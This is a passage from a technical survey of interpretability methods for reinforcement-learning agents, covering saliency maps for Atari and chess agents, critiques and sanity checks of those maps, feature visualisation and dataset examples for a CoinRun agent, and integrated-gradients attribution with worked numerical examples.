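
Three of the agents played better than human baselines. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching plain video, the researchers had thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, nearly all the saliency was on the agent's own paddle and hardly any on the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

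Another possible explanation is that the agent's memory already contained the ball's course, since the blur affects only the current frame and the agent had seen the ball in all the earlier ones. Changing the opponent's behaviour or the ball's path would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can score repeatedly above it. The left end of the wall became salient for the value function within about 20 frames and stayed salient for the next 70. In Space Invaders, saliency concentrated on a single alien before the agent shot it, which suggested that the agent was aiming its shots.

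The other three agents, for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, played worse than people. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of the car ahead. In Frostbite, it highlighted the goal at the top of the screen and not the next platform the agent had to jump to. For the Ms. Pac-Man agents, it highlighted corridors they had already emptied, but not the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, where they found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost, which plausibly explains why the map didn't highlight the ghosts.

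They also built agents that played well for the wrong reasons. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, encoding the move an expert agent ranked highest, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents had random hints. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games tested. This is the paper's best evidence for the method, because the researchers had planted the cause and knew where it was. The test was easy, though, because the cue was always in the same place and gave away the answer.

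In a survey, 31 students watched videos of a control agent and an agent that relied on hints playing Breakout, and judged which had the more robust strategy. From plain video, 11 chose the control agent and 15 chose the hint agent. With saliency maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the hint agent. The maps probably helped, but everyone had seen the plain videos first, so a second viewing might account for part of the change.

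### Maps for one chosen action

Because the blur score adds up changes in all the logits, a patch can score highly by affecting actions the agent was unlikely to take. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, wanted a map of what mattered for the chosen action. In their chess example, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position worse whatever the move, so the older methods mark it as salient. They also mark a black pawn whose removal leaves the value of the bishop move unchanged but makes another move more attractive.

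Their method, SARFA, scores each piece or patch in two parts. The first is specificity. For the chosen action â, compute

P(â) = e^Q(â) / Σ e^Q(a)

before and after the perturbation, and let Δp be the drop. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, Δp is zero, and the queen drops out. The second part is relevance. Leave out the chosen action, apply the softmax function to the remaining Q-values before and after, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two results, which measures how much the ranking of the alternatives has shifted. Then

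K = 1 / (1 + D) and S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, so the first has probability 0.58. Removing a knight that protects the bishop lowers the first value to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so Δp is 0.42, K is 1 and S is 0.59. Removing the pawn instead raises the second value to 3, so Δp is 0.33, K is 0.75 and S is 0.46. The pawn ranks below the knight, as it should, but the penalty is mild in this small example.

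Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players, with or without a saliency map. They also tried Iyer and colleagues' 2018 maps, which score an object by how much removing it changes the Q-value of the chosen action.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
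| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text describes the maps by Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map. On these figures, though, players who saw those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players who saw none, so a poor map can apparently be worse than no map.

The study shows that SARFA highlights pieces that matter to the solution. Stockfish had found the solution, so the map worked as a hint. But a player's success with the puzzle doesn't show whether the map describes how Stockfish reached the move.

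Chess has an advantage over Atari because taking a piece off the board usually leaves another legal position, so the perturbation is a meaningful change to the game. Puri and colleagues never removed a king. For Atari, they kept the blur. They acknowledge that removing pieces cannot show the importance of an empty square or file, and that scoring features one at a time ignores how the features work together.

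### Claims turned into predictions

Atrey, Clary and Jensen made the main criticism of this work in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They first surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. All 46 treated salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, the evidence was just more saliency maps from more games, so researchers had tested only two of the claims by changing the input.

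Some claims were too vague to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it's hard to say what observation would count against that. Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for such claims, with each part specific enough to be wrong: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

To test such claims, they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object before the game draws the frame. Blurring a frame changes its pixels but doesn't correspond to any change in the game. Reflecting the whole scene produces a new game state but preserves the relations between the objects. They tested agents trained with A2C, a relative of A3C, on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage and avoid enemies.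 For each edited state, they drew gradient maps, blur maps and the object maps of Iyer and colleagues.

The hypothesis about Breakout was that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the saliency should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, mirroring them, and in some versions also moving the ball and paddle. The saliency did not follow the tunnel. It weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right, so it depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

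This refutes the general claim about tunnels, but an agent that always digs in the same place might still aim at that tunnel and fail to recognise one elsewhere. The experiment also measured only where the saliency appeared, not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its place in a game that always unfolds the same way, and so to choose its next move. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and making it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of 1,000 steps. All four interventions changed the agent's reward, mostly because it died early, though by different amounts. The saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between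 the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was statistically significant for only one of the four interventions.

In this case the maps correctly identified the score as something the agent relied on. The agent played worse when the score was wrong, even though a good player doesn't need it. The maps didn't show how the agent used the score, or how much a given change would hurt its play.

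The last hypothesis, which the researchers formed by watching the maps, was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. In 1,000 recorded frames, saliency correlated significantly with distance for only two of the five enemies, and in opposite directions (0.119 and −0.275). When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, no correlation was significant and none was larger than 0.063 in size. The pattern they thought they saw in the maps was therefore not there. The agent may still avoid nearby enemies, since this test measured saliency and not collisions.

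Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploration, not explanation. They tested only three hypotheses in two games, which is a small sample for judging the maps themselves. The survey is harder to dispute, because it shows that researchers had mostly skipped the tests that would have exposed such mistakes.

### Replies, and networks with random weights

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replied that a failed hypothesis could mean either that the map misrepresents the network or that a person misread an accurate map. They also noted that forming and testing hypotheses by hand takes a lot of work. Puri and colleagues had compared their own maps with chess experts' choices, which Huber, Limmer and André said measures agreement with human reasoning rather than the agent's.

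Randomising a network's weights tests the saliency method itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced the same map however many layers they randomised.

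Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task can confound the check, and they constructed tasks on which guided backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well in a modified version of it. This might matter for Atari, because if the few objects on a plain background are also the ones that matter, even a random network may respond most to them.

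Huber and colleagues applied the check to DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game and five perturbation methods, including the blur maps and SARFA. The blur maps depended little on the output layer, which produces the Q-values. A map that hardly changes when that layer is randomised is poor evidence of why the agent preferred one action to another. The cause was how the blur maps score each perturbation. In their 2021 preprint, replacing the blur with black patches made little difference, while scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. This supports the reasoning behind SARFA, though a map that passes the check can still be misinterpreted.

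They also used an insertion test, which starts from a fully obscured frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the map is faithful, the agent's output for the chosen action should rise quickly. The results depended on what hid the pixels and which output they measured. Randomly generated maps beat every saliency method in Frostbite and Space Invaders when random noise hid the pixels and the measured output was the action's advantage over the overall value of the state.

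Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, defend guided backpropagation, which gave them the clearest and most stable maps of Breakout and Seaquest agents. Much of their evidence is judgement by eye, which the random-weight check was meant to replace. They have one persuasive case, a Seaquest agent that was scoring over 3,000 points even though the maps for the part of its network that estimates the value of a state looked chaotic. When they inspected that part, they found a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how two branches merged, programming errors that the agent's score would not have revealed.

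### Masks that a second network learns

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) trains a second network to draw the maps. The method, VisionMask, produces one mask per action while the agent's weights stay fixed. Training favours masks whose visible part is small and leads the agent to the target action, and whose hidden part alone leaves the agent undecided.

The evaluation covers the faithfulness, robustness and sparseness of the maps. Faithfulness measures include the insertion test, a matching deletion test, and accuracy, which is the share of frames in which the agent chooses the same action from the masked frame as from the full one. Robustness measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Sparseness is high when a few pixels hold most of the attribution.

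VisionMask preserved the agent's action in 99.6 per cent of Seaquest frames, compared with 44.6 per cent for the blur maps and 44.8 per cent for SARFA. In a driving simulator the figures were closer, at 98.1, 92.7 and 97.6 per cent respectively. But VisionMask, unlike the other two methods, trains on almost exactly this objective. Masked frames also never arise in normal play, so a mask that is enough to produce an action need not show what produced it in the full frame. Changing the filler from black to the background colour raised VisionMask's insertion score in Super Mario Bros from 51.7 to 67.5 per cent.

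Robustness scores can also be misleading, because a map that never changes is perfectly robust but gives the viewer no information. RISE, a method that averages over many random masks, had by far the best robustness scores, but its maps spread attribution almost evenly over the screen.

Zuo and colleagues do test some of their maps by removing objects from the game. VisionMask highlighted a piranha plant in Super Mario Bros, and when they removed it, the agent switched from moving left to jumping right. Removing the car ahead in Enduro made the agent accelerate, and removing a shark in Seaquest stopped it firing. These are the right kind of test, but they are selected examples. Removing objects of similar size that the map had not highlighted would show whether the map predicts the agent's response better than chance. In the user study, 63 people saw nine decisions with maps, and more than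 89 per cent found the maps helpful. This result is less relevant to whether the maps are right, because people might also have found wrong maps helpful.

### Shapley values

Blurring one patch at a time misses cases where two objects matter only together. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with this by adding features in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. With n features and v(C) as the output when only the features in the set C are known, feature i receives

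φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. Suppose the probability of moving left is 0.2 with nothing known, 0.6 with only the ball, 0.3 with only the paddle and 0.9 with both. The ball adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it receives 0.5. The paddle receives 0.2. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.7.

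The difficulty is defining the output when some features are unknown. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) averages the policy over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. This avoids impossible frames, but it can give credit to a feature the network doesn't use. For example, if Amidar's score rises steadily as the player moves along a fixed route, the score indicates roughly where the player is. The score would then receive some of the credit even if the agent never used it. Only changing the displayed score can show whether the agent uses it.

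*ReShap* assigns Shapley values to 16 numbers that a convolutional network computes from four Atari frames, so it also doesn't attribute to objects on the screen. The 16 numbers have no obvious names. Qian and colleagues then fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to copy the agent's actions, and evaluate it by its agreement with the agent, its score in the game and a study with people. They don't use the Shapley values to fit the model, so its success at copying the agent isn't evidence that those values are correct.

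### Saliency over the course of training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond most directly to Atrey and colleagues in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency on each labelled object over a fixed set of frames and follow the totals through training. They use "attention" to mean only an object's share of the saliency. They made their main maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They repeated the main results with gradient and perturbation maps.

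In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and a variant of it had about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks by the end of training, compared with only about 20 per cent for agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. The DQN-type agents should therefore depend more on how the bricks look. Beylier and colleagues tested this by changing the bricks' colour and measuring the change in reward as a fraction of the normal reward, with ten agents per algorithm. The DQN-type agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

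Here the map predicted which agents would fail and which change would make them fail, and the control shows that not every change has this effect. But the result concerns the colour of the bricks, and doesn't show what the DQN agents were using the bricks for.

They ran a similar test in a version of Pong with two balls. During training, some agents earned reward from only one ball, while others also earned reward when the second ball bounced off the paddle. Each agent was tested in 100 trials where it could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference.

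A third experiment is less conclusive. Agents controlling a simulated arm learned to press one of four buttons, and they attended mostly to the sensed position of the arm's joints. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved, and these attended more to the buttons but scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested the suspicion directly.

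The method needs someone to label the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss relations such as distance and speed. The claims about the Breakout tunnel and the approaching enemies in Amidar were about such relations, which a total for each object cannot capture.

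## The CoinRun agent and the failure of feature visualisation past its first layer

An Atari game plays out much the same way every time, so an agent can score well by memorising positions and sequences of moves. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that can generate a new random level for every attempt, so memorising any one level is of little use. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent whose network they designed to be easy to interpret. Gradient-based feature visualisation still failed past the first layer, but patches of real game frames showed what many of the features responded to.

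### The game and the agent's input

The player's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are walls, platforms, boxes to climb on, chasms with lava at the bottom, stationary buzzsaws, and enemies that move left and right. Touching a hazard kills the character. The level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps. Only the coin earns a reward, which is always the same, so the value function estimates the probability of reaching the coin, discounted for the time it will take.

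The generator builds each level from one of about 4.3 billion numbers, called seeds. It first picks one of three difficulty settings at random, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The layout therefore varies widely, but the pictures of the objects come from a small fixed set.

The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. To show movement, Cobbe and colleagues could have supplied several frames at once, as is usual for Atari, or given the network a memory, but agents learned fastest when the game painted the velocity into the image, as two small squares in the top left corner. The left square is black when the character moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed. The right square does the same for falling and rising. (A later version of the game, in a collection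 called Procgen Benchmark, leaves these squares out.)

Hilton's agent uses the version of CoinRun with the squares. It has no memory, so it chooses among its nine actions using only the current image. The researchers left out memory partly to simplify visualisation, because an optimised input is then a single image rather than a sequence.

### A network designed for interpretation

The researchers started from the network that *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) had used to train single agents on many tasks. When Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on unlimited levels, those with a network of this kind completed 98.3 per cent of new levels, compared with 90.0 per cent for those with an older network with three convolutional layers.

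The modified network has five convolutional layers, named 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a. Layer 1a has 16 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and each of the others has 32 filters of 5 by 5. A pooling step, which merges each block of four neighbouring positions into one, follows every convolutional layer except 2a. Dense layers of 256 and 512 units come next, and the last layer has ten outputs, one for the value function and nine for the policy's logits. If the filters move one position at a time, as is usual, each number in layer 2b depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, about a seventh of the screen.

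The researchers changed the pooling to improve the gradients. The pooling windows no longer overlap, so every position belongs to exactly one window, which removes one source of the checkerboard pattern in optimised images. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each window, with L2 pooling, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a window contains 4, 3, 0 and 0. Max pooling outputs 4, and the gradient reaches only the 4. L2 pooling outputs 5, with a gradient of 0.8 for the 4 and 0.6 for the 3, and these gradients change smoothly as the numbers change.

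They also removed the residual connections, which let information bypass a layer by adding the layer's input to its output. Without them, all the information the agent gets from the screen has to pass through every layer. The extra dense layers were meant to leave more room for non-visual processing.

Cutting the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to be the most important change. (The researchers count 12 in the network they started from, although Espeholt and colleagues count 15 in theirs.) The features that recognised objects had been spread over several layers and mixed with others that were harder to interpret, but in the 5-layer network they were concentrated in layer 2b.

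Training took around 2 billion time steps with PPO. The smaller network seemed to need larger batches of experience than the standard settings use to perform as well as the original. The finished agent failed about one level in 200.

The choice of network limits how far the results generalise. A standard 12-layer agent, whose object features are scattered, would presumably be harder to interpret with the same tools. But the design strengthens the evidence that feature visualisation fails, because the researchers had already removed some likely technical causes of bad images.

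### Clouds of colour

The researchers compared their agent with the image classifier GoogLeNet. For each of the first three channels in a layer, they optimised an image to activate a neuron at the channel's centre. The first layers of the two networks produced comparable images. In an intermediate layer, GoogLeNet produced its usual detailed patterns, while layer 2b of the CoinRun agent produced featureless clouds of colour.

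The success in the first layer counts for little. There, a neuron's activation is just a weighted sum of pixels,

a(x) = w · x + b,

wherever it is above zero. The gradient with respect to the image is w, the filter itself, whatever the image contains. Each step therefore adds another faint copy of the filter, until the filter dominates the picture. Plotting the weights directly would show the same thing. Only in later layers does the search have to find an image that satisfies several filters at once, and in the CoinRun agent that is where it broke down. Rupprecht and colleagues had met a similar failure with their Atari agent.

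### Attempts to repair the images

The researchers changed the method in several ways, but none had a noticeable effect on image quality. They judged this by eye, which is adequate for telling a cloud from a coin but might miss a small improvement.

The researchers began with jitter, which for layer 2b shifted the image at random by up to 8 pixels, an eighth of the screen's width. Too much jitter is probably not the cause of the clouds, because neither smaller nor larger shifts improved the images. It could have produced them by itself because each neuron has a fixed position. If a neuron responds to a small, sharp pattern, a large shift moves the pattern out of place, so an image that still activates the neuron after every shift may have to be roughly uniform. The researchers considered random rotation and scaling less suitable for a game screen.

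The images tended to use colours at the limits of what a pixel can show, such as pure red, cyan or black, towards the middle. Perhaps the search was using these extreme colours to raise the activation, and limiting them would make it find a shape instead. The researchers also tried adding a penalty on the squared activations of the first layer, at various strengths. This shrank the region of extreme colour, but no shape appeared in its place.

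They also changed what the search maximised. A single channel may be a poor target if the network never activates it alone, so they tried the caricature objective, which starts from a reference image r and maximises

a(x) · a(r),

where a(x) and a(r) are lists of a layer's activations for the new image and for the reference. If the reference activates three channels at 2, 0 and 1, the search maximises twice the first channel plus the third, and so exaggerates whatever the layer detects in the reference. Caricatures are often among the easiest visualisations to make work. They failed here too, which suggests that a badly chosen channel was not the problem.

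For the same reason, the researchers tried combinations of channels found by NMF. This test was weaker than it sounds because nearly every NMF direction for this network was close to a single channel, so maximising one was much like maximising a channel.

The remaining attempts changed the agent's training. The researchers retrained it on a version of the game with procedurally generated sprites, the small pictures that represent objects, so that it could no longer rely on a few fixed pictures. They also tried adding noise to the images, both independently for each pixel and correlated between neighbouring pixels. A filter can average away much of the independent noise by summing over a few neighbours, but this works less well when the neighbours share the same error. Both changes were meant to make the agent learn more robust visual features, which might then have produced recognisable images.

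Last, they briefly tried adversarial training. For a classifier with weights θ, this means minimising the average of

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the classifier's error on image x with label y. Before each update, the program looks for the small change δ that does the most harm, and the classifier then trains on the altered image. It learns to ignore small changes that people would not notice either.

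There was good reason to expect adversarial training to help. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 classifiers with and without it, then generated images that maximised features in the layer before the output, using no penalty or jitter. The ordinary classifier's images looked meaningless or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The adversarially trained classifier's images were recognisable. For a given feature, they showed the same concept whatever the starting image, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most.

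The CoinRun researchers did not take adversarial training very far, so their failure with it is weak evidence against it. It may also work less well on agents than on classifiers. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that adversarially trained Atari agents were still sensitive to some imperceptible changes to their inputs. But adversarial training was one of the least thoroughly tested repairs, even though it had the strongest support from work on classifiers.

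### The explanation from visual shortcuts

The researchers believe feature visualisation failed because CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. An agent can identify the game's objects from small configurations of pixels, like the filter that finds a coin from two pixels, and such shortcuts behave unpredictably on the images that feature visualisation searches through.

This would also explain why the clouds appear in layer 2b, whose features correspond to objects in the game. To change a pixel, the gradient from 2b has to pass back through layers 2a and 1a. If these contain mostly memorised arrangements of colours, the image will be built from whatever excites those arrangements, even when the feature in 2b reliably detects coins during play. Poor features in the early layers would then degrade the images for every layer above them.

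The researchers observed only that the optimised images were clouds, that the repairs did not help, and that the early layers seemed, on inspection, to respond mostly to particular combinations of colours. They did not isolate the pixels that trigger the coin feature, for example by pasting a few of them onto an empty stretch of background and measuring the response. They also did not explain why the search produces clouds of extreme colour in particular.

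The experiment with generated sprites could hardly have counted against the explanation. Better images would have supported the idea that the original sprites were too simple. When the images did not improve, the researchers concluded that the agent could still solve the modified game with shortcuts. They may be right, because new sprites do not force the agent to learn shapes if a patch of colour still distinguishes a coin from a saw. A stricter test would include decoys with the same colours and small details as the coin, so that the agent could recognise the coin only by its whole shape. If an agent mastered that game and its images still looked like clouds, that would be evidence against the explanation.

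Visual ability is also not enough to produce good images, as Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary classifier shows. The shortcut explanation works better as an account of why the usual remedies made no difference to this agent. Dai and colleagues' robot-arm agents give it some support, since more varied scenes led to more structured images in their hidden layers.

### Dataset examples in layer 2b

The researchers had much more success with dataset examples. They recorded a few thousand observations from the agent's play, spaced well apart, and passed them through the network. They used NMF to reduce the 32 channels of layer 2b to 16 directions. For each direction, they found the observations and positions with the strongest activation and cut out the corresponding patches of the screen. They limited how many patches could come from the same position to keep them varied.

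The researchers named the directions by looking at the patches. Some names are specific, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle", "step" and "top left corner of box". Several directions respond to the left or right end of a platform, and others to short or long left-facing walls. Four of the 16 names contain an "or", among them "agent or enemy moving right" and "velocity info or left edge of screen", and one of these four ends in a question mark. A person could still state what most of the directions meant, even though the optimised images for this layer showed nothing. Interpretable features were much harder to find in the other layers. The researchers connect this with the random placement of objects in CoinRun's levels, an idea they developed into the diversity hypothesis.

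Ordinary dataset examples can hide part of what a feature does in CoinRun, because position matters much more on its screen than in a photograph. The character is always in the centre and the velocity squares are always in the top left corner. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, but the dense layers have separate weights for each position. The network can therefore use one channel to detect velocity in the corner and an unrelated object elsewhere, and the dense layers can still tell the two apart. If the patches that activate the channel most strongly all come from one part of the screen, they show only one of these uses.

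To deal with this, the researchers found the observation with the strongest activation at each screen position and put its patch there. They limited how often the same observation could appear. The resulting mosaic has the layout of the game screen and fades to transparent where the response is weak.

The mosaic for the coin feature has coins on the right and is mostly transparent on the left. This is expected, because the character approaches the coin from the left and stays in the centre of the screen, so coins never appear in the left half. But the mosaic also contains white velocity squares in the top left corner, and the feature responds strongly when the character is moving right at full speed. Setting this channel to zero to blind the agent to coins would therefore also remove some of its information about speed.

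### Causes and their companions

Like photos of cows on grass, dataset examples from games often show objects together, which makes it hard to tell which one a feature responds to. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. A patch with a coin in it may well contain part of the wall, and the patch alone doesn't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't show how much of the coin matters. If the feature responds to two yellow pixels, its top patches still contain complete coins, since those are where the yellow pixels occur. The name "coin" therefore describes when the feature is active during play, but the feature may still rely on a crude shortcut.

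Choosing only the strongest responses can also exaggerate a minor cause. Suppose a feature's activation rises by 5 for a platform and by 1 for a buzzsaw. The patches with the highest activation, 6, all contain both. A person might well name the feature after the buzzsaw. Something like this probably happened with the direction named "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All of its displayed patches contain buzzsaws, but during play it often responds to platforms without buzzsaws.

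Optimised images should do better here, because they should leave out things that only happen to appear alongside a feature. But *Feature Visualization* warns that the weaker the constraints on the search, the less connection the images have with the network's real inputs. The CoinRun images had no connection with those inputs.

Even on classifiers, it is hard to detect any advantage of optimised images over other aids in separating causes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, participants judged which of two parts of an image, if covered by a square, would change a unit's activation more. They were right 67 per cent of the time with optimised images, 66 to 67 per cent with other aids, including dataset examples, and 60 per cent without any images to help them. The failure of optimised images on the CoinRun agent may therefore matter less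 than it seems. To learn whether the coin feature depends on the coin, the wall or a few yellow pixels, one would have to change each of them separately in real frames and measure the response.

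## Positive and negative attribution in the CoinRun agent

The researchers used dataset examples to name most features in layer 2b of the CoinRun agent, but naming a feature does not show whether it affects what the agent does. They therefore used attribution to divide the agent's value function, its estimate of the probability of reaching the coin, among the layer's activations, and used the result to trace the agent's mistakes. To test whether the agent relies on the features they had found, they then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard at a time.

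### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

The network computes the value V(x) of a screen x in two stages. The layers up to and including 2b turn the screen into a list of activations A(x), and the remaining layers, together called F, turn these activations into the value:

V(x) = F(A(x)).

Attribution to layer 2b concerns only F. The simple rule multiplies each activation by the gradient of F with respect to it, which is how Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, had attributed GoogLeNet's outputs to its hidden layers. This rule goes wrong when F levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

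f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The function f rises from 0 to 1 as x grows from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the simple rule assigns x zero attribution, although f would be 0 if x were 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual activations. The CoinRun researchers used zero as the baseline and raised all the activations in proportion, so that a fraction α of the way along the path they equal αA(x). By the chain rule, F changes along this path at the rate

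dF/dα = Σ Aᵢ(x) · ∂F/∂aᵢ,

with the gradient taken at αA(x). Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes the total change in F, which is F(A(x)) − F(0), or V(x) − F(0). The right side is a sum with one term for each activation, and that term is the attribution:

attributionᵢ = Aᵢ(x) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (αA(x)) dα.

The attributions therefore sum to V(x) − F(0), a property called completeness. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to x = 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, so multiplying it by 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the function's output.

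Any path from 0 to A(x) gives the same total but may divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight path always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and play the same part in the function. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

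### A coin and a buzzsaw on one screen

Suppose that layer 2b had only two features, a coin feature with activation c and a buzzsaw feature with activation s, and that

F = 0.6 + 0.3c − 0.1s − 0.2cs.

The last term makes a buzzsaw more harmful when a coin is also in view, perhaps because the buzzsaw then lies between the agent and the coin. On a screen with c = 1 and s = 1, F is 0.6, the same as when both features are inactive, so the two attributions should sum to 0.

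The gradients are

∂F/∂c = 0.3 − 0.2s and ∂F/∂s = −0.1 − 0.2c.

At c = s = 1, the gradients are 0.1 and −0.3. Multiplying them by the activations gives attributions of +0.1 for the coin and −0.3 for the buzzsaw. These sum to −0.2 because the simple rule assigns the full interaction, −0.2, to each feature.

Along the straight path, c and s both equal α, so the gradients are 0.3 − 0.2α and −0.1 − 0.2α. Integrated gradients splits the interaction equally between the two features. Because α averages ½, the attributions are +0.2 for the coin and −0.2 for the buzzsaw, which sum to 0 as they should.

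In practice a program has to approximate the integral. The CoinRun researchers averaged the gradients at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. These values of α average 0.55, slightly above the correct 0.5, so the example comes out as +0.19 and −0.21, which sum to −0.02.

Ten points is fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues advise. They found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, and used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They also recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in the output. Ten may still be enough for the CoinRun agent, since F covers only the later layers of a small network, but this depends on how nonlinear F is, which may vary between screens.

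*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) has since compared both rules with direct interventions in a small language model. Each intervention replaced one hidden feature's activation with its value on another sentence and measured how much the model's output changed. The gradient at a single point, multiplied by the change in activation, predicted this effect well for most features. It underestimated the effect in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients with ten points was much more accurate. This suggests that the extra computation matters most when many nonlinear layers lie between the feature and the output.

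Integrated gradients remains in use because it scores all the parts of a layer at once, whereas replacing activations one by one takes a separate run of the network for each, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. But integrated gradients is no longer the most accurate method of its kind. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones fitted to the input, did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

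### Good news and bad news

The CoinRun researchers suggest reading positive attribution to the value function as good news about the agent's chances and negative attribution as bad news. Each attribution belongs to one channel at one position, so they can draw it over the screen where the network detected an object.

Positive and negative attribution are measured relative to F(0), the value when layer 2b is completely inactive. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero, such as a black image for a classifier. In CoinRun, a value near zero would mean that the agent was almost certain to fail, so it would be far from a neutral baseline. The researchers found that F(0) was of the same order as the average value, so positive attribution roughly means that a feature raises the estimate above its level for an ordinary screen.

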